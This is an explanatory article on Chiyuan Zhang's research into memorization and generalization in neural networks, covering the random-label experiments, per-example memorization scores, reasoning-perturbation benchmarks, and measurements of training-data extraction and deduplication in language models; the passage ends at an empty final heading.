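# Chiyuan Zhang's research on memorization and generalization in neural networks

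## Who Chiyuan Zhang is, and the test with random labels

Chiyuan Zhang is a computer scientist at Google, and the conference site Underline lists him at Google Research. He studies memorization and generalization in neural networks, which are what the networks retain of particular training examples and how well they perform on examples outside the training data. He received his doctorate in 2018 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he was a student of the learning theorist Tomaso Poggio. In the summer of 2016 he was an intern at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups. His best-known paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), came out of that internship, and he wrote it with Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals. It won one of three best-paper awards at the 2017 International Conference on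 Learning Representations, according to the blog post *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization: My Thoughts and Notes* (2017). His public record consists of technical papers and talks. The computer science bibliography dblp lists his work up to October 2025, including many entries on memorization, privacy and unlearning and none on AI policy.

### Training, testing and the meanings of "memorization"

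A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets those values. For an image classifier, a training example is an image with a label such as "dog". The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), goes through the examples a few at a time and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on those examples. One pass through all the data is called an epoch. A language model trains on text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it, which is called next-token prediction.

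Researchers then measure the model's error on test data, which come from the same source but were not used in training. The generalization gap is the difference between the error on the training data and the error on new data of this kind. A model with no training errors and a 14% test error has a gap of 14 percentage points. A model with a wide gap has overfitted. The textbook worry is that an overparameterized model, one with more parameters than training examples, can fit chance patterns in its training data and will therefore overfit. Large image networks are overparameterized, yet many have small gaps. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces this puzzle to work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014, and credits the 2016 paper by Zhang and his co-authors with sharpening it.

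"Memorization" is a looser word. Zhang (2023), in *Quantifying and Understanding Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, a talk at MIT, listed several things that people in the field mean by it:

- A curve with too many degrees of freedom bends to pass through every noisy data point.
- A classifier learns outliers, or examples with wrong labels.
- A generative model copies its training data. Zhang gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a classic novel, and the model continued with several paragraphs of the book, British spellings included.
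- An attacker recovers training data from a model's weights, its internal activations or the gradients from training.

Membership inference is a related privacy attack in which the attacker guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. The attacker does not recover the example, but membership alone can be sensitive, for instance when the training data are the records of patients with one disease. In most of the talk, Zhang used another notion, a score for each example that compares models trained with and without it. The 2016 paper studies an extreme case of the second item on the list, in which labels are correct only by chance.

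### The randomization test

The test involves training a standard network twice, once on a standard dataset and once on a copy in which each label has been replaced with a random one. A picture of a dog may now be labeled "airplane", and it keeps that label throughout training. Everything else stays the same, including the network, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. Since the random labels have no relation to the images, nothing the network learns from them can carry over to test data. One would expect training to stall, or at least to slow down badly.

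Zhang and colleagues ran the test on two image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they compared six versions of the data:

- true labels;
- partially corrupted labels, where each label has a chance *p* of being replaced by a random class;
- random labels throughout;
- shuffled pixels, with the same rearrangement of pixels in every image;
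- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image;
- Gaussian images, made of pure noise with the same mean and variance as the real pictures.

The networks fitted all of them. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for runs without data augmentation or weight decay. Inception and AlexNet, used here in reduced versions, are convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The last two rows are for plain multilayer networks, one with three hidden layers and the other with one, with 512 units in each layer.

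| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
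| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception reaches perfect training accuracy with either the true labels or random ones. Random guessing among ten classes scores 10%, so changing only the labels widens the network's generalization gap from about 14 points to about 90. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, even though the team had not tuned any settings for the task.

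Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The error stayed high at first because the labels of different images pull the weights in unrelated directions. Once it started to fall, it fell quickly. Networks began to fit random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than random labels on real photographs. The paper's tentative explanation is that noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels.

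In the runs with partially corrupted labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, including the wrong labels. Test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew. A network can therefore learn the signal left in the data while also memorizing the noise.

The paper also examines three regularizers, which are additions to training that discourage overfitting: weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and data augmentation (adding cropped or recolored copies of the images). They improved test accuracy, but the networks still generalized without them. Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.05% with augmentation and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%, accuracy was 77.84% with all three regularizers, 72.95% with augmentation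 alone and 59.80% with none. Regularizers also did not reliably prevent networks from fitting noise. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

In one exception, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels on CIFAR-10. The paper mentions this in a sentence and does not pursue it, but it means that an ordinary regularizer can sometimes prevent memorization. The random-label experiments also left out data augmentation. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), which reproduced part of the results, points out that the leading ImageNet models all rely on augmentation, so the experiments give an incomplete picture of networks used in practice.

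### Why the standard bounds become empty

Learning theorists try to prove in advance that a model's gap will be small. Their usual result is a generalization bound, an upper limit on the test error that holds with high probability. The limit is the sum of the training error, a term for the complexity of the model class, and a remainder that shrinks as the amount of data grows. The model class is the set of all functions the network can compute with some setting of its weights.

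Rademacher complexity is a common choice for the middle term. Take the *n* training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and toss a coin for each, writing the result as σᵢ = +1 or −1. Find the function *h* in the class *H* that best matches the tosses. Then average over all possible tosses:

R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If *h* outputs +1 or −1, each match adds 1 to the sum and each mismatch subtracts 1. A class that contains a single function scores 0 on average, because it matches half the tosses. A class of functions that can match any sequence of tosses scores 1, the maximum. The tosses are random labels, so the formula nearly describes the experiment. The networks in the experiment chose among ten or more labels, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same holds for related problems with two labels. Their networks should therefore score about 1. With that score, the bound guarantees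 only that the test error is at most the training error plus 100 percentage points, which is true of any classifier.

The VC dimension, an older measure, is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way, and bounds based on it fail for the same reason. Uniform stability describes the training algorithm, measuring how much the outcome can change when one example is replaced, but its definition also ignores the actual labels. A quantity that ignores the labels has the same value in both runs, so any valid bound based on it has to allow for the 90-point gap with random labels and cannot guarantee a gap as small as the 14 points seen with true ones.

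### A small network that fits anything

The experiments show that SGD finds weights that fit random labels. The paper adds a theorem about how few weights are needed. For any *n* distinct points in *d* dimensions, and any *n* target values, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that outputs exactly those values. The network is

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(⟨a, x⟩ − bⱼ, 0)

where *a* has *d* entries and there are *n* thresholds bⱼ and *n* output weights wⱼ.

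The proof starts with a direction *a* along which all the points have different positions. The points are numbered in that order, and one threshold is placed just below each point, so that thresholds and points alternate along the line. The first point lies above only the first threshold, so it activates one unit, whose weight w₁ can be set to give the right output. The second point activates the first two units. With w₁ already fixed, w₂ can be set to make up the difference. The remaining points can be fitted in the same way. In matrix terms, the system of equations is triangular with no zeros on the diagonal, so it always has a solution.

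For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images that the team cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three color channels, the formula gives 102,352 weights. The networks in the table have at least eleven times as many. The theorem therefore rules out the idea that networks of ordinary size generalize because they are too small to memorize their training data. It does not show that training would find weights that memorize the data, or that those weights would be any use on new images.

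The same puzzle exists in much simpler models. A linear model with more weights than examples can, in general, also fit any labels, and infinitely many settings of its weights do so equally well. Each SGD update adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so if the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it is the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. SGD therefore leads to this solution even though the training objective doesn't favor it, an effect called implicit regularization.

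Such solutions can generalize well. A kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs, fitted the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset exactly and had a 1.2% error rate on test digits without regularization. But according to the paper, minimizing the norm is only a very small part of the explanation. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved.

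### Replies and the dispute over classical theory

An early reply, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), came from Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues in Montreal. They accepted that traditional theory does not explain the result, but argued that networks treat real data differently from noise. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different starting points. With real data, the network got some images right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, which suggests shared patterns that it picks up early. With noise images, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. The network also learned simple patterns first when some labels were random, as test accuracy peaked before it had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels.

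Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could hinder networks from fitting random labels while barely reducing their accuracy on real data. This is consistent with the AlexNet exception, and it qualifies the 2016 paper's negative assessment of regularizers. Regularizers may not be why networks generalize, but some of them do slow memorization. The group concluded that a useful measure of capacity has to depend on the data. They wrote that it remained unclear why networks find solutions that generalize.

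Poggio had objected from the start to the claim that classical theory could not explain the findings. Introducing Zhang's talk in 2023, he apologized for having teased his former student about it, and said it had taken him six years to prove that he himself was right. He did not give the proof then, so his remark is evidence of his view, not that the view is correct. He also called the paper a milestone for demonstrating, with deep networks on CIFAR, that a model can fit its training data exactly and still generalize, though he thought people should have known this already from a classical linear example.

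The original team returned to the question in *Communications of the ACM* with *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021). They restated the test as a way to rule out theories, since a measure that comes out the same on real and on randomized data cannot be a good measure of generalization. They also surveyed newer work on tighter bounds, implicit regularization and "double descent", where test error falls, rises, and then falls again as models grow. They judged that a full mathematical account was still a challenge. *Technical Perspective*, the journal's companion piece, also called the question a fundamental new theoretical challenge.

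Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees with both titles. Andrew Gordon Wilson, of New York University, argues that suitable theory had existed for decades, in PAC-Bayes bounds and in the simpler countable-hypothesis bounds. For errors measured between 0 and 1, the simpler kind states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

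Here P(h) is a weight given to each function *h* before anyone looks at the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. The weight of the function that training found now matters, rather than the size of the class. A natural scheme gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions, so a network whose file compresses to *C* bits gets a weight of roughly 2 to the power −C.

For random labels, this bound is uninformative, as it should be. There are 10ⁿ ways to label *n* images with ten classes, so the average labeling can have a weight of at most 10⁻ⁿ. With that weight, the square root is at least √(ln 10 / 2), or about 1.07, for any amount of data, so the bound exceeds 100%. For true labels, it can be informative. Wilson cites a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%. He also cites Dziugaite and Roy, whose 2017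 PAC-Bayes bounds pass the randomization test because they are informative for real MNIST digits and uninformative for noisy labels.

Wilson also argues that the behavior is not special to neural networks. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, fits CIFAR-10 exactly even with some of the labels altered, and its test accuracy declines gradually as more labels change, as in the 2016 experiment. Even a 150th-order polynomial behaves similarly if training penalizes the higher powers more heavily. It can fit pure noise, but it fits a nearly straight line when the data lie on one. Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for this tendency toward simple solutions that does not rule out any others.

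The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wilson agrees that Rademacher complexity and the VC dimension fail. The 2016 paper's conclusion that nobody had yet discovered "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple" went too far, because compressed size is such a measure. The 2021 conclusion omits the sentence. In the 2016 paper's defense, although PAC-Bayes theory dates from the 1990s, the informative bounds for neural networks that Wilson cites begin in 2017, and he concedes that those for large networks with a single fixed set of weights became visible even later.

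The test rules out explanations based on the size of the model class or on any other property that ignores the labels. It also makes it hard to argue that explicit regularizers are the main reason networks generalize. It does not explain why training on real data produces a function that generalizes. A compression bound helps only in part, because it is computed after training. It can show that the trained network is simple enough to generalize, but not why training produced a simple network. The 2016 paper considered SGD as a possible explanation. Wilson doubts that SGD is essential, since ordinary gradient descent on the full dataset does nearly as well, and even drawing weights at random until some fit the data can give competitive results. He suspects that simple solutions take up most of the space of good fits in large networks, and calls the reason an open question.

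Architecture also affects how well a network generalizes. Inception and the three-layer network in the table have similar numbers of parameters and both fit their training data perfectly, but Inception classifies 86% of new images correctly and the three-layer network only 52%. The test scores a whole model at once, so it does not show which of the 50,000 real images a network has memorized and which it could have classified without having seen them.

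## Scoring which training examples a model has memorized

The generalization gap describes a whole model. A similar comparison works for a single example, but it takes several models. The IN models had the example in their training data, and the OUT models did not. The example's score is the difference between the two groups:

mem(x) = average performance of the IN models on x − average performance of the OUT models on x

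For an image classifier, performance is the share of models that give the image its dataset label. If the OUT models do nearly as well as the IN models, the other training examples were enough for them to learn the label. If only the IN models predict that label, they have memorized it.

Vitaly Feldman introduced this definition for classifiers in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He also showed that the mean score of the training examples, averaged over possible datasets, equals the generalization gap. The Inception network's 14-point gap on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to a mean score of about 0.14. That could come from a seventh of the images scoring 1 and the rest 0, or from every image scoring slightly above 0.

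### Using the same models for every example

The direct way to compute the scores is to remove one example, retrain the model many times, put the example back and repeat for the next. Training is random, so comparing just one model trained with the example to one trained without it gives an unreliable score. For 50,000 examples, getting the standard error below 0.1 would take millions of training runs.

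Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoid this by training each model on a random subset of the data and recording which examples the subset contained. Every model is then an IN model for the examples in its subset and an OUT model for the rest, so one collection of models yields a score for every example. The number of training runs needed depends on the desired precision and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

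As a hypothetical example, suppose 400 models each train on a random 25% of a collection of documents. Each document then has about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. If the IN models predict 62% of a document's words correctly and the OUT models 30%, its score is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. Another document, with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.77, scores only 0.03. Both groups of models predict the second document better than the first, but training on it improves accuracy only slightly.

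The shortcut slightly changes what the score measures. If the collection contains one other document very similar to the one being scored, an OUT model trained on 25% of the data has probably not seen that document either. The scored document can therefore score higher than it would if it alone were removed from the full collection. Larger subsets reduce this problem but leave fewer OUT models. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% subsets for their image experiments.

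### Why memorizing rare examples can help

Feldman devised the score as part of an argument that accurate models sometimes have to memorize. A class such as "peacock" contains many subpopulations, a few common and most rare. When Zhang looked through the memorized peacock images in ImageNet, he found white peacocks, which he had not known existed.

Suppose a dataset of *n* images contains exactly one white peacock. A classifier that has learned from blue peacocks may get it wrong, and can then fit it only by memorizing its label. If white peacocks make up about one in *n* of all images, memorizing this one probably lowers the test error by an amount on the order of 1/n. If they are far rarer, the benefit is negligible. One picture isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. But in a long-tailed distribution, subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n add up to a substantial share of the data,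 so ignoring them all would raise the test error considerably. The best strategy is therefore to memorize every such singleton, including the useless outliers.

The argument extends to a mislabeled image that is the only one of its kind, because the algorithm has no better guess than the label it was given. When the correct label is clear from many similar images, memorizing the wrong one can do harm.

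In the simplest version of Feldman's model, the cost of not memorizing is

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once in *n* draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples under a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each singleton that the model fails to fit then adds about 0.47/n to the error. Singletons make up about 17% of the sample, and an algorithm that does not fit them ends up about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

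The result assumes that a model cannot predict a subpopulation's label well before training on one of its members, and that learning one member helps with the others. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets, and that memorization can hurt when many labels are wrong. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves for several simple classification problems that an accurate learner has to retain less information about its training data as the number of examples grows.

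### Removing the memorized images

To test the theory on real data, Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet-50, a common image network, 2,000 times on ImageNet and 4,000 times on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. Low-scoring images looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. But Zhang reported in his 2023 talk that on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, removing some memorized images helped slightly.

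The theory also predicts that a memorized image should help with particular test images, namely those from the same rare subpopulation. To look for such links, Feldman and Zhang measured influence, which applies the same formula to a different example:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = average performance on x′ of models trained with x − average performance on x′ of models trained without x

They looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 964 training images and 888 test images. For 774 of the test images, only one training image had an influence that large.

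They then retrained without the 964 images, less than 2% of the training set. In the published version, test accuracy fell by 2.46 ± 0.36 points, comparable to the effect of removing 11,000 random images. The preprint reports a drop of 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 linked test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

This is good evidence that the influence estimates identify real dependencies. The comparison with 11,000 random images is less informative about memorized images in general, because Feldman and Zhang chose the 964 for their effect on this very test set. Some pairs are also accidents of data collection. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from one series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar-looking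 but separate scenes. The ImageNet comparison avoids the selection problem because its images were chosen by memorization score alone, and its advantage over random images was smaller.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first paper to test the theory on language. It used influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. The 2025 survey describes its results as supporting the theory.

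Feldman and Zhang point out that, if the theory is right, limiting memorization will reduce accuracy most on subpopulations with few training examples.

### Scores for documents

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the score to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021, final version 2023). They wanted to separate rare information, such as the details of one event, from phrases and facts that appear in many documents. They called the score counterfactual memorization because it compares what a model does with what it would have done if it had not been trained on a given document.

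Performance here means per-token accuracy, the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly from the true text before them. The team used news articles from RealNews, web pages from C4, and Wikipedia articles from the English part of Wiki40B. For each collection, they took the first 2²¹ documents (about 2.1 million) and trained 400 models, each on a random 25% of those documents. Each model had about 112 million parameters and trained for 60 passes over its data.

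The highest-scoring documents were unusual. In RealNews, an announcement printed in capital letters scored 0.65, while a page mixing English and Arabic and a recipe with a list of ingredients each scored 0.58. Reports of specific events, such as a story about a Texas student's suspension (0.28), tended to score in the middle. Text made from templates was among the lowest-scoring. Two articles about stock options, identical except for the company and the figures, scored about 0.04 each. When a document has many near-duplicates, the OUT models were usually trained on some of them, so its score is low even if the models can reproduce it.

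A low score can also mean that a document is too hard. Even the IN models often did poorly on badly formatted or foreign-language text, which left little difference between the groups. Documents of intermediate difficulty had the highest scores.

To find out how many models it takes to get a stable ranking, the team split the 400 models into separate groups of equal size, ranked the documents with each group and compared the rankings. The rankings from small groups differed, but agreement began to level off near its maximum with 96 models per group, and the rankings started to converge at 192. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that it is accurate. In his talk, Zhang named the lack of any ground truth for memorization and influence as a limitation.

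### Tracing a prediction to a document

Zhang and colleagues also used the same 400 models to measure how much each training document influenced predictions on each document in a validation set, which is kept out of training. For most validation documents, no single training document had more than a tiny influence, because the models had learned the relevant patterns from many sources, but predictions on a few depended strongly on one training document.

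At an influence of 0.38, the two documents were the same Reuters article, stored under web addresses that differed only in whether they began with "http" or "https". At 0.12, two websites carried nearly the same report about a book by Pope Benedict XVI. At 0.07, two accounts of one ice hockey game differed slightly in wording. The team saw no relationship between documents with an influence below 0.02.

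Documents with strong influence generally had high memorization scores, but a high score did not guarantee strong influence. Influence dropped for documents scoring above 0.4, possibly because many of them were low-quality text that did not help predict other documents, and others had no counterpart in the validation set.

The team also examined 24,576 texts written by Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all of RealNews. The largest influences were about half as strong as on the validation set. This experiment is only indirect evidence about Grover, since it measures how well the small models predict Grover's text, not what Grover would have written without a given article.

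### Cost, scale and cheaper estimates

Scoring the three text collections required 1,200 training runs, which would be infeasible for a large commercial model. The small models also made 60 passes over their data, far more than large models usually make, and began to overfit at around the fifth. Memorization kept growing with further passes, so the size of the scores is a poor guide to memorization in a large model that has seen most documents once. The kinds of documents that scored highest and lowest may generalize better to large models, but the team did not test this at larger scale.

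In an early attempt to save computation, Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099. The earlier layers had already been trained on every image, and most of the memorization had taken place there.

Newer methods reduce the number of models or replace the OUT models with something cheaper:

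- *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model's error on a training string with its error on unseen strings of similar frequency. This avoids retraining, but in the experiments the researchers drew their strings from a known distribution. For ordinary web text, nobody knows the distribution.
- *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models, trained in the same way on a random split of the data, give an estimate that is correct on average. A single pair is noisy, however. Given how much the rankings from small groups varied in the earlier study, it is better suited to averages over many documents than to a verdict on one.
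- *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) applies the score to reward models, which learn from people's choices between two answers and help to train chatbots. To save runs, the researchers held out all of a user's choices together. They could still hold out each choice only five times, and they warn that the estimates may vary widely as a result.

### Changing the question instead of the training data

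When retraining is impractical, researchers can alter a problem that a model has solved and see whether the model can still solve it. Zhang co-authored two studies that use this method to study reasoning.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used "Knights and Knaves" puzzles. Each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who from their statements. A program generates the puzzles, changes one statement or part of one, and computes the new answer. The memorization score is

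LiMem = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

In a hypothetical example, a model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those after the change has a score of 0.50.

The team tested 17 existing models. Apart from OpenAI's o1, none solved more than 70% of puzzles with two characters or 11% of those with eight. The team then fine-tuned (further trained) two models on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. These models solved nearly all of the easier training puzzles but often failed when a puzzle changed slightly. On training puzzles with eight characters, the memorization score reached about 0.5.

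A score above zero does not prove memorization. A model that has memorized nothing but solves any puzzle of this kind with 70% probability would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The fine-tuned models generally scored higher on their training puzzles than on new ones, which is stronger evidence of memorization.

The same models also got better at new puzzles as they memorized more. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-character puzzles, with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new puzzles of that size, up from almost none. Guessing would solve one in 256. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, improved even when every training answer contained at least one error, perhaps because the answers were still partly right. GPT-4o-mini did not, though it did improve when at most half of the answers were wrong. As in the image experiments, memorization and generalization increased together, but here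 the study does not show that one caused the other.

Researchers have since trained models on the puzzles. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), for example, uses them for reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. High accuracy on the standard versions is therefore weaker evidence of general reasoning than it was in 2024.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to competition mathematics. Twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark in two ways. The simple version can still be solved with the original method, while the hard version has similar wording but needs a different, more difficult method. Both versions have new answers, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the old one. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 18 models tested, all of which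 newer systems have long since surpassed.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47 | 91.04 | 78.14 |
| GPT-4o | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52 | 58.42 | 38.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.56 | 31.54 | 10.04 |

The hard versions really are harder, so the drops in the last column are not by themselves evidence of memorization. The errors are better evidence. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the task is to find the probability that they were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and each must have been sitting next to the one before. The answer is now 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the problem to the old one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues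 read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's (eight errors) and about 25% of Claude's (five errors) to this kind of memorization. These samples are small, and the classification rests on the readers' judgment.

They also ran a more controlled comparison, giving models the original problem and its solution in the prompt. Nearly all models then did better on the simple versions. On the hard versions, the large commercial models solved 24% to 40% of the problems they had previously missed, but following the old solution also led them to fail some problems they had previously solved. For most models, the net gain was less than 5%.

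## Measuring how much training text a language model repeats

Testing for extraction takes less computation than measuring counterfactual memorization, because it needs only the finished model and its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee, Zhang and three colleagues (2022) prompted the model with the openings of passages from its training data and checked whether it continued each one with exactly the words that came next. This method is still a common way to measure memorization, according to *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026).

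### The extraction test

The paper defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain some *k*-token string *p* immediately followed by *s*, and the model outputs *s* when prompted with *p*. The model uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step and so gives the same output every time. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

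In the experiments, *s* was always 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. The team mainly studied the GPT-Neo family, four public models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, 825 gigabytes of books, web pages, code and other text. Testing all of it would have taken one graphics processor over 30 years, so the team drew two kinds of sample.

A uniform random sample shows how much of the Pile a model can reproduce, but it contains very few heavily repeated passages, so the team also built a sample balanced by length and number of copies. For each length from 50 to 500 tokens, they sorted passages into narrow bands by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and took 1,000 from each band, for a total of about 500,000 passages. Because the balanced sample contains far more repeated text than the Pile does, its percentages are useful for comparisons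 but not for estimating what share of the Pile a model has memorized.

### Three relationships

In the balanced sample, extraction increased log-linearly with each of three quantities. Multiplying a quantity by a fixed factor added a roughly fixed number of percentage points to the extraction rate.

- **Model size:** A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. At that rate, doubling the size adds about 6 points.
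- **Number of copies:** Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but the rate climbed steadily as copies increased. With 150 tokens of prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of passages that occurred 100 times.
- **Prompt length:** The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

The last result means that short prompts miss much of what a model has memorized. This makes extraction harder for an attacker who doesn't already have the text, but also makes it harder for an auditor to find everything that could leak.

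A model can also complete a passage it hasn't memorized, for instance by continuing a sequence of numbers, and larger models are better at this. To measure the effect, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models of similar size, trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, and GPT-2's rate did not grow with model size. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Better guessing therefore explains little of GPT-Neo's result. Since the two collections may overlap, GPT-2 could have memorized some of the passages it completed.

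The rates were much lower in the uniform sample. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token passage, the largest GPT-Neo model completed it 7% of the time, and the largest GPT-2 model 2% of the time. The team estimated that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the GPT-Neo model but not from the GPT-2 model.

This is a lower bound because the test uses one prompt and one generated continuation per passage, and only one answer counts as correct. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, found up to 5.6 points more. The test also counts a continuation that appears elsewhere in the Pile as a failure. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data.

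The effect of model size held in other model families, but the effect of the number of copies was less regular. In the T5 models, which fill in deleted words, passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to reproduce than those with 159 to 196, because many passages in the first group were mainly blank space. The OPT models had learned from a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. Even the OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. The team could not tell whether better data curation or different data caused this. The 19-point figure comes from one model family and one sample, so it does not predict the rate for other models.

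### Removing the duplicates

If repetition makes training text easier to extract, removing repeats should reduce extraction. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) tested this on C4, the collection of web pages. Zhang helped with the project's scope, data analysis, plots and writing. C4's creators had already removed many repeated paragraphs, but the team still found 61,036 copies of one 61-word sentence of advice about wedding designs. The validation set contained another 61 copies, so a model could improve its score there by memorizing the sentence.

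The team built two tools. One joins the whole dataset into a single string and sorts all its suffixes, the stretches that run from any point to the end. Copies of a passage end up next to each other in the sorted list, so one pass finds every repeat of 50 tokens or more. The other tool compares the five-token sequences in different documents to find near-duplicates, such as travel advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. It flagged 3% of the documents in C4 and nearly 14% of those in RealNews.

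Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on the versions cleaned with each tool. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt, and the team measured the share of tokens that fell within passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one epoch, the share was 1.93% for the original data, 0.19% without near-duplicates and 0.14% without exact repeats, a reduction of at least tenfold. After two epochs, the reductions were about sixfold and ninefold. The cleaning did not make the models worse at predicting new text in general.

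Deduplication has limits. When Carlini and colleagues tested these models with prompts, removing exact repeats cut extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, probably because it missed some near-copies. Lee and colleagues also warn that deduplication does not protect passwords or medical records, which should never be in the training data.

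### Why extraction and counterfactual memorization disagree

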